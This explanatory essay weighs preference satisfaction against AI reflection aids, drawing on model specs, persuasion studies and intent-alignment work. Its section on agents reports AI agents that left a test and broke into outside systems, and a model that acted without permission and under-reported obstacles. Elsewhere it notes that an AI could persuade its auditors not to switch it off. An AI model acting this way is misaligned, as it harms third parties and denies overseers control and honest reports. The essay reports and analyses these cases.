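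Rodemann and colleagues also report an experiment with two ways of choosing each next word from GPT2-XL, an old language model. The first method scored higher on a measure of similarity to human writing, by 87 to 83. The second scored higher on an explicit standard that rewards coherent text that doesn't repeat itself, by 90 to 82. Human judges preferred the second method's text for coherence, by 66% to 34%. So the explicit standard predicted people's preferences better than similarity to human writing did. But the measures were themselves judged by human preference, so the result shows a better way to satisfy preferences rather than a replacement for them.

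Consistency rules also give little guidance on what anyone should aim for. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose more substantial requirements, under which AI systems would pursue competence, which includes getting the user's problem solved, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these requirements a non-negotiable floor, and chose them because people can check each one against something other than approval, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. Above the floor, assistants can adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as those over how much a career should serve one's family.

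Kazeev and Phan's complaint about preferences differs from Bau's. They think people can know exactly what they want and still want things that keep their institutions corrupt. In surveys they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated norms because people who tolerate bribery might negotiate a norm that allows it.

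They make honesty a limit rather than one goal among several because a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate a treatment's prospects so that a patient keeps taking it. Similarly, an assistant that expected the accountant to thrive as a teacher could hide how many teachers leave. With honesty as a limit, the assistant can choose what to emphasise but can't mislead her, which protects her whether or not she knows what she wants.

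However, this minimum standard can't determine which career she should choose. Competence needs a measure of success, which Kazeev and Phan say is the user's goal. If she can't decide whether she cares more about her salary or being useful, there is no clear goal by which to judge the assistant's help.

The floor also leaves more moral questions open than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They note that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A requirement to stay within the law therefore wouldn't stop an assistant from recommending it there. Evidence of harm would stop it if the assistant judged success by the child's health rather than by obedience, but somebody has to choose that measure. Kazeev and Phan also relax the honesty requirement slightly to suit users. They accept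 that a model too strict to draft a sales pitch will lose its users to a less strict one, so they would hold models to a higher standard than the surrounding society, but not a perfect one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies have written down how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, described the 2025 edition as a chain of command with five levels, which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's announcement of that edition, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, stressed customisation and intellectual freedom within guardrails. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude,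 and is the final authority on them. It relies less than the Model Spec on ranking whose instructions take priority, and more on Claude's judgement.

The two documents are closer on how to treat a user than this difference suggests.

| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | Follow them within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, and look for the intent behind the words | Read them neither too literally nor too liberally |
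| Deeper goals | Say so if the conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision | Attend to the aim behind a request and to standards the user hasn't stated |
| Wellbeing | Don't flatter users, and support their ties to other people | Care about users' long-term wellbeing, and don't encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| Autonomy | Don't steer users towards an agenda | Respect users' choices about their own lives, including choices Claude wouldn't make |

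If the accountant asked for help with her teaching application, an assistant that followed either document would help her write it. It would mention that the training year is unpaid if she seemed not to know, and carry on if she still wanted to apply. Both documents leave choices about her own life to her, so for those choices they refine preference satisfaction rather than replace it. They are close to Christiano's intent alignment, with some added guidance for when a request conflicts with a longer-term goal. The constitution also borrows from idealised preferences, since it uses what users would endorse on reflection to assess their reliance on Claude, though not to plan their lives.

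Both documents depart from giving users what they want when that would seriously harm others, however well informed the users' wishes are. Both also compare the model to a conscientious worker, which holds it to the kind of role norm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

One commenter in an online discussion of *Claude's new constitution* describes a choice between an obedient AI and a virtuous one. The commenter reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer, because a model with long-term goals might decide to undermine human oversight for the greater good, while one that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. This is a good argument for keeping a model's own goals modest, but a weaker one against Anthropic's constitution, which gives a high priority to not undermining human oversight.

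Neither document came from a negotiation among everyone affected. *Claude's constitution* credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that ideal reflection gives a single answer, with significant parts. Many other people and several Claude models also contributed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI revises its document as it collects feedback, and describes tests of how well its models follow it. The accountant can move to another assistant if she dislikes the rules, which is a weak form of consent that the pupils she might teach can't give.

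### Does the problem return one level up?

People wrote all of these norms, values and axioms. If they don't know what they want from their own lives, they may not know what they want from an assistant either.

This objection is only partly right about people's ignorance. The accountant has never taught, but she has dealt with many advisers, and she can say with some confidence that she doesn't want one who flatters her or hides the drop-out rate. This kind of choice is familiar to her, and people judge familiar choices better. Her experience with human advisers may not carry over completely to AI, however, since no human adviser talks to millions of people at once. The moral graph paper concedes that the best values for an AI system in a therapeutic setting may differ from those for a human therapist.

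The objection has more force if people construct their values while being asked about them. Participants in the moral graph trial said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already had or helped form new ones, and the trial doesn't show which. This matters a great deal if the graph is supposed to record what people already care about. It matters less for negotiated norms, because parties to a contract often work out what they want while bargaining, and that doesn't void the contract. But if the negotiation creates the norms, it has to be fair, and it matters who takes part and who writes the first draft.

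Norms also have a practical advantage over personal preferences because researchers can test them repeatedly. They can put a proposed norm to new groups, change the wording and reverse the stories, then keep only the norms that people still accept. They can't test the accountant's choice of career this way, because each interview may change her mind before the next. A norm that people accept under every wording could still be a product of the questions, but it would at least be stable enough to train a model on. Outsiders could also notice mistakes more easily in a published norm than in a reward model, although a mistaken norm would affect every user.

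An assistant's influence on its users is harder to deal with. People who talk to an assistant every day will help decide what a good assistant is, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering model more. After a few years of flattery, users might sincerely vote for a norm that allows it. Locking in the norms before that happens would have the same drawback as initial reward.

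An assistant has to apply even a good norm to a particular person. If everyone agrees that it should help the accountant make an informed choice, that norm still doesn't determine whether it should mention the school holidays or the starting salary first.

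## How can AI help people reflect and understand, and how well does it work?

When it is unclear whether to mention the school holidays or the starting salary first, an assistant could ask the accountant what she needs to find out. This would help her reach her own decision, whether or not she started with a preference. A system built to do this is a reflection aid, like the light in Bau's fable or Perry's chatbot diary. Its value depends on whether talking to it improves people's thinking, which researchers can test.

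### Computers as clerks

Computers in the 1950s solved problems that people had already formulated. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted them to help people formulate problems as well. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of results to a common measure, then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He proposed that machines do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals and judged the results. The machine could also draw a graph in several ways "if the human operator is not sure what he wants".

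The engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the building after each change. It calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. He has no blueprint to copy, unlike the Minecraft players in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, and his lists of requirements grow as he works. The clerk helps him discover what he wants by showing him the consequences of each idea.

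Licklider and Engelbart had little reason to fear that a computer serving as an architect's clerk would persuade the architect to design a different building. But a language model's recommendations, arguments and flattery can influence the goals that Licklider left to people.

### Koralus's case against nudging

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this influence creates a dilemma. Modern life gives people more decisions than they can think through, and AI will probably add to them. People who refuse AI's help may lose agency, meaning the ability to act effectively, especially if their competitors accept it. But if they accept it, they may lose autonomy, because the system that frames their options also sets their priorities. Koralus calls this second danger "autocomplete for life".

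One apparent solution is to have AI nudge people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are unavoidable because people always choose in some setting, and the setting affects the choice. He counts a sunny day or a full moon as "choice architecture". Koralus thinks this stretches the term too far, because a choice can have a setting that nobody designed to steer anyone. Similarly, many old cities grew up without a planner, and calling their streets urban planning doesn't show that planning was inevitable.

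His main objection is that nudging at scale would interfere with learning. Market prices and scientific knowledge both come from many people trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting. A nudge instead relies on one designer's picture of the world. Enrolling employees in an index fund by default may suit most of them today, but people who have never had to think about their pensions are less likely to notice when the default stops suiting them. An AI system could extend this problem to almost every decision a person makes.

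Sunstein hopes that AI will improve nudges by fitting them to each person. Koralus replies that it is harder to hold anyone to account for personalised nudges. If an accountant and her neighbour are both considering teaching, and her assistant stresses the school holidays while the neighbour's stresses the salary, neither will see that someone is trying to influence teacher recruitment. People also discover some of their values by making decisions, so an assistant that took part in all of the accountant's decisions could shape the standards she later used to judge it.

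These arguments work best against steering by a company or government. They are weak against a nudge the accountant sets up for herself, such as a Wednesday evening reminder to fill in the form. Koralus accepts that people need some defaults, because nobody can deliberate about everything. He offers no evidence that nudged people adapt worse than others, and in the pension example the benefit of saving is much more certain than the harm to anyone's ability to adapt.

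### An assistant that asks

Koralus wants AI to work more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win them over to a particular answer. A student who disagrees with the tutor may still have learned a great deal. Koralus thinks a question can change someone's mind without taking the decision away from them, because they answer it by their own standards, whoever asked it.

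Koralus calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which further relevant questions they considered. Suppose someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a restaurant, and would make the same choice after thinking about it. Then a banner showing today's most popular dish makes them worry about missing out, so they order that instead. The banner gave them information, but it moved them to a choice they would probably abandon on reflection. Manipulative questions can do the same, so Koralus requires the system to seek the truth.

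It also has to stop at the right point, because endless questions lead to paralysis. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether the people at another table are even lovelier. Koralus thinks communities gradually work out which questions are worth asking about a subject, and he calls a structured set of these questions an inquiry complex. Teachers who used to do other jobs could probably supply a good set for the accountant.

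Suppose she writes on Wednesday, "The college wants my answer by Friday. Should I accept?" One assistant replies, "Yes. You've been saving teaching courses for three years, and you've told me you want more useful work. Shall I draft your resignation?"

Another AI first tells her that the training year is unpaid and asks whether she could still cover the mortgage. She could, but only just. It then asks what she would miss about her present job. She says she wouldn't miss the spreadsheets, but she did enjoy the afternoon she spent teaching a junior colleague to read a balance sheet. "Would you enjoy doing that with thirty children if only five were listening?" She doesn't know. "Then perhaps you could find that out before Friday. Is there a school that would let you sit in tomorrow?"

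The first answer may be right, and it takes her ten seconds to read. But she could follow it without noticing that she doesn't know whether she likes classrooms. The second conversation reveals this and gives her a way to find out, but it takes longer and leaves her without a recommendation. If she had asked when the college office closes, the second approach would only have annoyed her.

Koralus asks for eight design features, most of which concern who controls the system.

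| Feature | What it could mean for the accountant |
|---|---|
| Seeking equilibrium | It asks the few questions most likely to matter to her decision, with as little effort for her as possible |
| Personal inquiry complexes | It draws its questions from communities she has chosen, such as working teachers |
| Privacy | Her employer can't read her doubts, so she has no need to censor them |
| Security | A training college can't plant text that changes its advice |
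| Control and ownership | The provider can't change how it questions her without her permission |
| Mutual educability | It learns from her and, if she allows it, from other people's assistants |
| A marketplace | She can switch to a rival assistant or a different set of questions |
| Modularity | She can install a better language model without giving up control of the rest |

Engineers could check most of these directly. Erotetic equilibrium is much harder to check, because nobody can ask the accountant every relevant question. A rough test would be to question her again a month later, using someone else's list of questions, and see whether her judgement stayed the same. Koralus reports no trial of such a system.

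### Four kinds of success

A conversation with a reflection aid could help the accountant in several ways. It might correct a false belief, such as her estimate of how many teachers leave. It might give her a preference that stays the same next month and doesn't change with the wording of the question. It might make her happier with her decision two years later, or better at thinking through her next big decision without the assistant.

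Any of these can happen without the others. She could learn exactly what teachers earn and still be torn. A flattering assistant could give her a stable preference for a career that makes her miserable. So a study that finds one kind of improvement shouldn't count as evidence for the rest.

### More accurate beliefs

The evidence is strongest for changing people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that persuaded them, and GPT-4 Turbo replied with counterarguments to that evidence. A comparison group talked to the same model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories that weren't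 discussed also fell.

A 20% fall would take a belief from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so the average participant became less sure of the theory without giving it up. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Costello and colleagues have since posted a "data-only correction archive", whose description repeats the 20% figure.

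Later studies extended the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that it reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, which have a very long history. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from blind trust in machines.

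Koralus cites the original experiment as an early sign that AI can change people's views while preserving their autonomy. It is an awkward example for him because the model argued against participants' views in favor of a set conclusion, rather than helping them explore an open question. A defender could reply that the participants changed their minds because of evidence, and that a change lasting two months has survived at least some further thought.

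But false beliefs can also last two months, and AI can argue for them too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which frontier models, instructed to mislead people, increased their belief in conspiracy theories. The harm was reversible. On average, debunking was no more effective than promoting the theories, but it was more likely to change someone's belief by a very large amount and had roughly three times as much effect on what people were willing to write and post. One model refused most requests to promote a conspiracy theory.

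The conversations improved people's beliefs because the model had good evidence and somebody had told it to use that evidence honestly. The conversational format doesn't guarantee accuracy. An honest assistant could probably correct the accountant's beliefs about salaries, workload and drop-out rates, but a fact-checker couldn't rate whether the work would be worth the pay cut.

### Clearer preferences

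In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) started from the idea that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, and designed a conversation to help them do it. In their first study, 21 people watched a computer character collect apples in a small world divided into four orchards, each with an owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger in an unavoidable accident.

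Each person first commented on a few examples. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was using to judge them, and suggested others to consider. The person could agree, disagree or revise their earlier comments. They were then asked about the new example for which the system's prediction was least certain. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to try to predict how that person would judge other examples, in effect serving as a personal reward model.

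Blair and colleagues compared this method with one that used examples and explanations but no reflective conversation, and with small neural networks trained on people's judgements.

| How the system learned | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation, with 4 to 6 examples | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgements | 59% | 79% |
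| Neural network trained on everybody's judgements | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first task, so the conversation doubled the margin over chance, from 9 points to 18. Pooling everyone's judgements was useless there because people meant such different things by "respectful". They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same set. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, and a network trained on 30 simple judgements did much better than the conversation. So if an assistant only has to predict people's answers, collecting more of them may be a better use of people's time than 15 minutes of reflection.

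These results show that the system understood people better after the conversation, but not that the people understood themselves better. In interviews, several said that their idea of respect had changed, sometimes because the system had suggested a feature they hadn't thought of. They may have discovered what they cared about, or adopted the suggestion. Everybody judged the test examples after the conversation, which gave the reflective system an advantage because it had access to the conversation that helped shape their judgements.

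Blair and colleagues didn't test stability either. That would have required bringing people back some weeks later, showing them the same examples in a different order, and comparing them with people who had never had the conversation.

### Agreement in groups

People often work out what they think by talking to others. The Habermas Machine is an AI system designed to help groups do this. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports testing it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and held a simulated election to choose which to show. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

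The system still works by predicting preferences, like the reward models behind chatbots, but people can respond to its prediction before anyone treats it as their view. In the main experiments, they preferred the statement revised after their responses to the first one about two-thirds of the time. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's share of the group, and the revisions raised it to 0.36.

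Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine can beat a professional mediator.

Discussion through the machine brought people's opinions closer together. The gap between the percentage of a group on one side of the question and the percentage on the other grew by about eight points on average. When one member of a five-person group changes sides, turning a 3–2 split into 4–1, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change is like one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. The gap didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. A human mediator may have the same effect,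 since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement.

In 60% of rounds, participants said that their view hadn't changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their present view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. The machine may have put into words what they had meant all along, or their views may have shifted without their noticing, as in some of the choice-blindness experiments.

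A further 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the machine in three weekly sessions as a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so people could have converged on a mistake. The researchers measured opinions immediately before and after each set of discussions, so it is unclear whether the new views lasted.

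Agreement helps a group that has to act together, but it isn't evidence that the group is right or that its members will stay convinced. Agreement may also be unfair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would distort their votes in the simulated election. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet miss the chance to form them.

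### Better judgement without the tool

In one small example, chess grandmasters learned new ways of thinking from a machine. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal workings for chess ideas that human players rarely use. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept only ideas that were new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples, reasoning that a person might then be able to learn them too.

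Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles without help. All four did better the second time, but with so few players and no control group, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess because the machine is much stronger than any person and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A reflection aid for the accountant would have no comparable set of right answers to check against.

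Trials with comparison groups in schools and offices suggest that the tool's design matters a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised mathematics. The ordinary chatbot improved scores during practice by 48%. A tutoring version, which gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers, improved them by 127%. When the students took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version removed nearly all of that harm, but its users did no better than the students who had practised without AI.

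Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among software developers. In their experiment, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Developers who had asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so the more curious developers may have learned more anyway.

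A 2025 trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools had a more encouraging result. Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted messages for mathematics tutors, who checked each one before sending it. Pupils in this group solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. The tutors praised LearnLM's Socratic questions. The trial was small and tutors checked every message, so it is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would work for a teenager using it unsupervised.

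These results give some support to Koralus's worry about learning. People who get answers from AI can do better while using it but worse once they no longer have it. Giving them questions and hints instead of answers seems to reduce this loss, and under supervision may leave them better off. But the participants were learning mathematics, programming or chess, where somebody could mark their work. The trials don't show whether someone who talks through one career decision with an assistant will make the next one more wisely on their own.

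### Greater satisfaction later

The best evidence on whether people are later satisfied with their choices comes from medicine, and most of it doesn't involve AI. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that explain the options for a treatment or test and help people consider what matters to them. A 2024 Cochrane review led by Dawn Stacey combined 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. People who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately, and more often chose an option that matched their stated values. However, the aids made no clear difference to regret in the trials that measured it.

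This could mean that most people come to terms with whatever they chose, which would fit the evidence that people overlook their ability to recover from bad events. Or the other patients may have had good enough advice from their doctors. Either way, better understanding doesn't reliably reduce regret, and a designer who promises both needs separate evidence for each. The conspiracy, reward-model and group-discussion studies didn't measure whether people were satisfied with a later decision.

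A suitable trial would be slow but not especially difficult. Researchers could recruit people who are considering a career change and randomly assign each person an assistant that makes recommendations, an assistant that asks questions, or a plain list of facts. After a month, they could ask about the decision again in different words to see whether the person's preference had held. After two years, they could ask whether people were glad of their choice. Since people's standards may have changed by then, it would also help to record facts such as how well they were sleeping, whether they were behind on the mortgage, and whether they had applied for their old job.

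## Can help with reflection replace following people's intentions?

Even if the assistant that asks questions did better in that trial, we would learn about only one kind of decision. Most days the accountant wants a formula fixed, a letter shortened or a train booked, and questions about what she really values would only slow her down. Intent alignment suits these requests well, and its defenders also have an answer for the harder decisions.

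### Helping someone who doesn't know what she wants

An assistant that is aligned in Christiano's sense doesn't need a theory of what would make the accountant's life go well. To book the train, it needs a date, a station and some idea of when to check with her. Roughly, it should ask when

chance that she would object × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting her

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of her time. If there is a 20% chance that she would dislike the font on her application, and changing it would take two minutes, she would lose an average of 0.4 minutes if the assistant guessed, so it should guess. If there is a 5% chance that she would object to its asking her boss for a reference, and the trouble would take ten hours to repair, she would lose an average of 30 minutes if it guessed, so it should ask. Asking would still be right if the 30-minute estimate were ten times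 too high, so the assistant needs only a rough idea of what she wants.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has applied similar thinking to much more powerful systems. ARC wants to get systems to report information that their overseers lack, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone writing for ARC explained that it hopes to train systems to propose actions that people like. A commenter worried that such systems would satisfy wants that people would rather not have, such as a wish to hurt others to get ahead.

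ARC replied that AI should give people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" and keep their options open in the meantime. On this view, alignment doesn't replace people's own decisions about how to reflect and what to value. If AI takes part in that process, people should choose when and how, rather than being forced into it by competition between companies. ARC's writer said that every proposal they had seen for replacing moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad. ARC therefore accepts much of Bau's premise, but treats it as a reason to build systems that follow intentions safely.

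ARC's report on ELK, quoted in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, sketches how this could work for someone who can't judge the distant future. The accountant would judge only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and whom she trusts to judge after that, which by default is herself tomorrow. Tomorrow's accountant then chooses the next delegate, and after many rounds the delegates have learned enough to have opinions about questions that today's accountant can't yet understand.

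She may not notice slow changes if she judges them one day at a time. Suppose her preference for teaching starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an assistant's enthusiasm for finance jobs lowers it by 0.001 a day. Each day she would approve of the person she will be the next day, but after a year her preference would be about 0.14. ARC's scheme lets her question the system about the versions of herself she might delegate to, so she could ask how she will differ in a year. But this helps only if she thinks to ask and objects to the answer before her preferences have changed so much that it no longer bothers her.

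### What a reflection aid owes its user

A reflection aid can have the wrong aim, like any other assistant. Suppose a training college pays for one, and it asks the accountant about the school holidays and her love of explaining things, but never about the unpaid year. She might find every question fair and still make the decision the college wanted. This aid is misaligned by Christiano's definition because it isn't trying to do what she wants it to do. A reflection aid therefore has to be aligned with its user's intentions for its questions to be useful.

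The definition is less helpful when the aid means well. To explain something, the aid has to try to make her understand it, and what she understands affects what she wants. If she learns that the training year is unpaid, she might no longer want to teach. A rule against changing her wants would forbid the aid from telling her this, even though it is the most useful fact the aid has.

A more workable rule is that the aid should try to improve her understanding without favouring either job. Developers could test for this by giving the aid two simulated accountants with the same circumstances, one leaning towards teaching and the other towards finance. If the aid mentions the drop-out rate only to the first, it may be favouring finance. But it may just be challenging what each accountant already believes, so the developers would have to check whether it challenges the second as much. The test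 would miss anything the aid leaves out of both conversations.

### Agents that ignored plain limits

Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Some of the worst failures of 2026 did not involve anybody's hidden desires. In July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test, broke into outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that they did this while trying to complete their assignment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

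In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It could continue a task without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools even when that was unsafe, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. But it was better at finishing tasks where earlier models gave up, and Jain said it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

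Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI had been willing to release GPT-6 Astra, so the successor may no longer have the shelved model's problem with scope, but it still has some of the problem with reporting.

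These cases are the best argument for putting intention-following first, because people don't need help with reflection to know that they don't want their software breaking into another company. Good reflection also depends on honest reports. If an agent handling the accountant's application doesn't tell her that the college has queried her references, she'll spend the week before the deadline thinking about the wrong problem.

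Critics can fairly reply that instructions rarely state their limits. The accountant might tell an agent to "get everything ready for the college" without considering whether it may pay £25 for a transcript or write to her old tutor. The more an agent can do, the more of these gaps there are. But she could fill most of them in seconds if the agent asked, so they are a reason to ask permission more often and only a weak reason to explore her values.

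### Does avoiding catastrophe come first?

Some researchers think that finer questions about values can wait. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, but in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He said that getting AI to handle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree was not the difficulty he had in mind. Nearly everyone knows that they want to live, even though they may not know what they want from their careers, and they can keep reflecting on such questions if they survive.

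This argument seems right about what to work on first in the most powerful systems, if one thinks the danger is anywhere near that large. But it is a much weaker reason for a company to neglect the assistants that already advise people about their marriages, because the company can employ people to work on both.

AI's influence over what people want is also part of the risk of human extinction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that a system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people auditing it. An off switch is no protection if the AI can talk its owner out of pressing it. Research on how AI changes people's minds therefore matters to those who worry about extinction as well as to those who worry about AI shaping what individuals want.

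### Who chooses the questions?

Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the best measure so far of how much a conversation with AI can change people's views. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

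| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on full pay, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, and professional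 canvassers raised it by 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to match the debaters' length and speed. Across all groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

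When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about people's political opinions, but less so about decisions people make within days, such as replying to a college or sending a resignation letter, because an influence that lasts only a week can still affect them.

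The study is only indirect evidence about reflection aids, because the researchers told the AI to persuade people with information rather than questions. Its findings about questions are mildly reassuring. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own methods, and all of them were trying to persuade their partners of openly assigned positions. An aid could also try to steer the accountant by combining the two methods, using questions to choose the subject and then supplying facts about it.

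Short, patient messages wouldn't be enough to protect her either, because the AI that wrote at human speed was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. Koralus would have her choose the questions from communities she trusts. This makes it harder for one company to steer her, but she has to choose well in a field she doesn't know. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). As a simple precaution, she could check the questions against a list from working teachers, which wouldn't require understanding how the assistant works.

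### Do people want questions, and will companies offer them?

Some people say they know what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the 1,500 answers in which PRISM participants described, in their own words, how an AI system should behave.

| What people asked for or rejected | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty, considering several viewpoints and asking clarifying questions | 18% |
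| Rejected AI that pushes a position or is biased | 18% |
| Obedience | 5% |

The 18% and 5% figures don't establish that people prefer an AI system that asks questions to one that obeys. The researchers don't say how many in the prudence group mentioned clarifying questions, and people may not have mentioned obedience because they take it for granted in a machine. The survey also didn't ask whether anyone wanted an AI system to question their goals. Respondents wrote only about 40 words each, so the answers show what came to mind first. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

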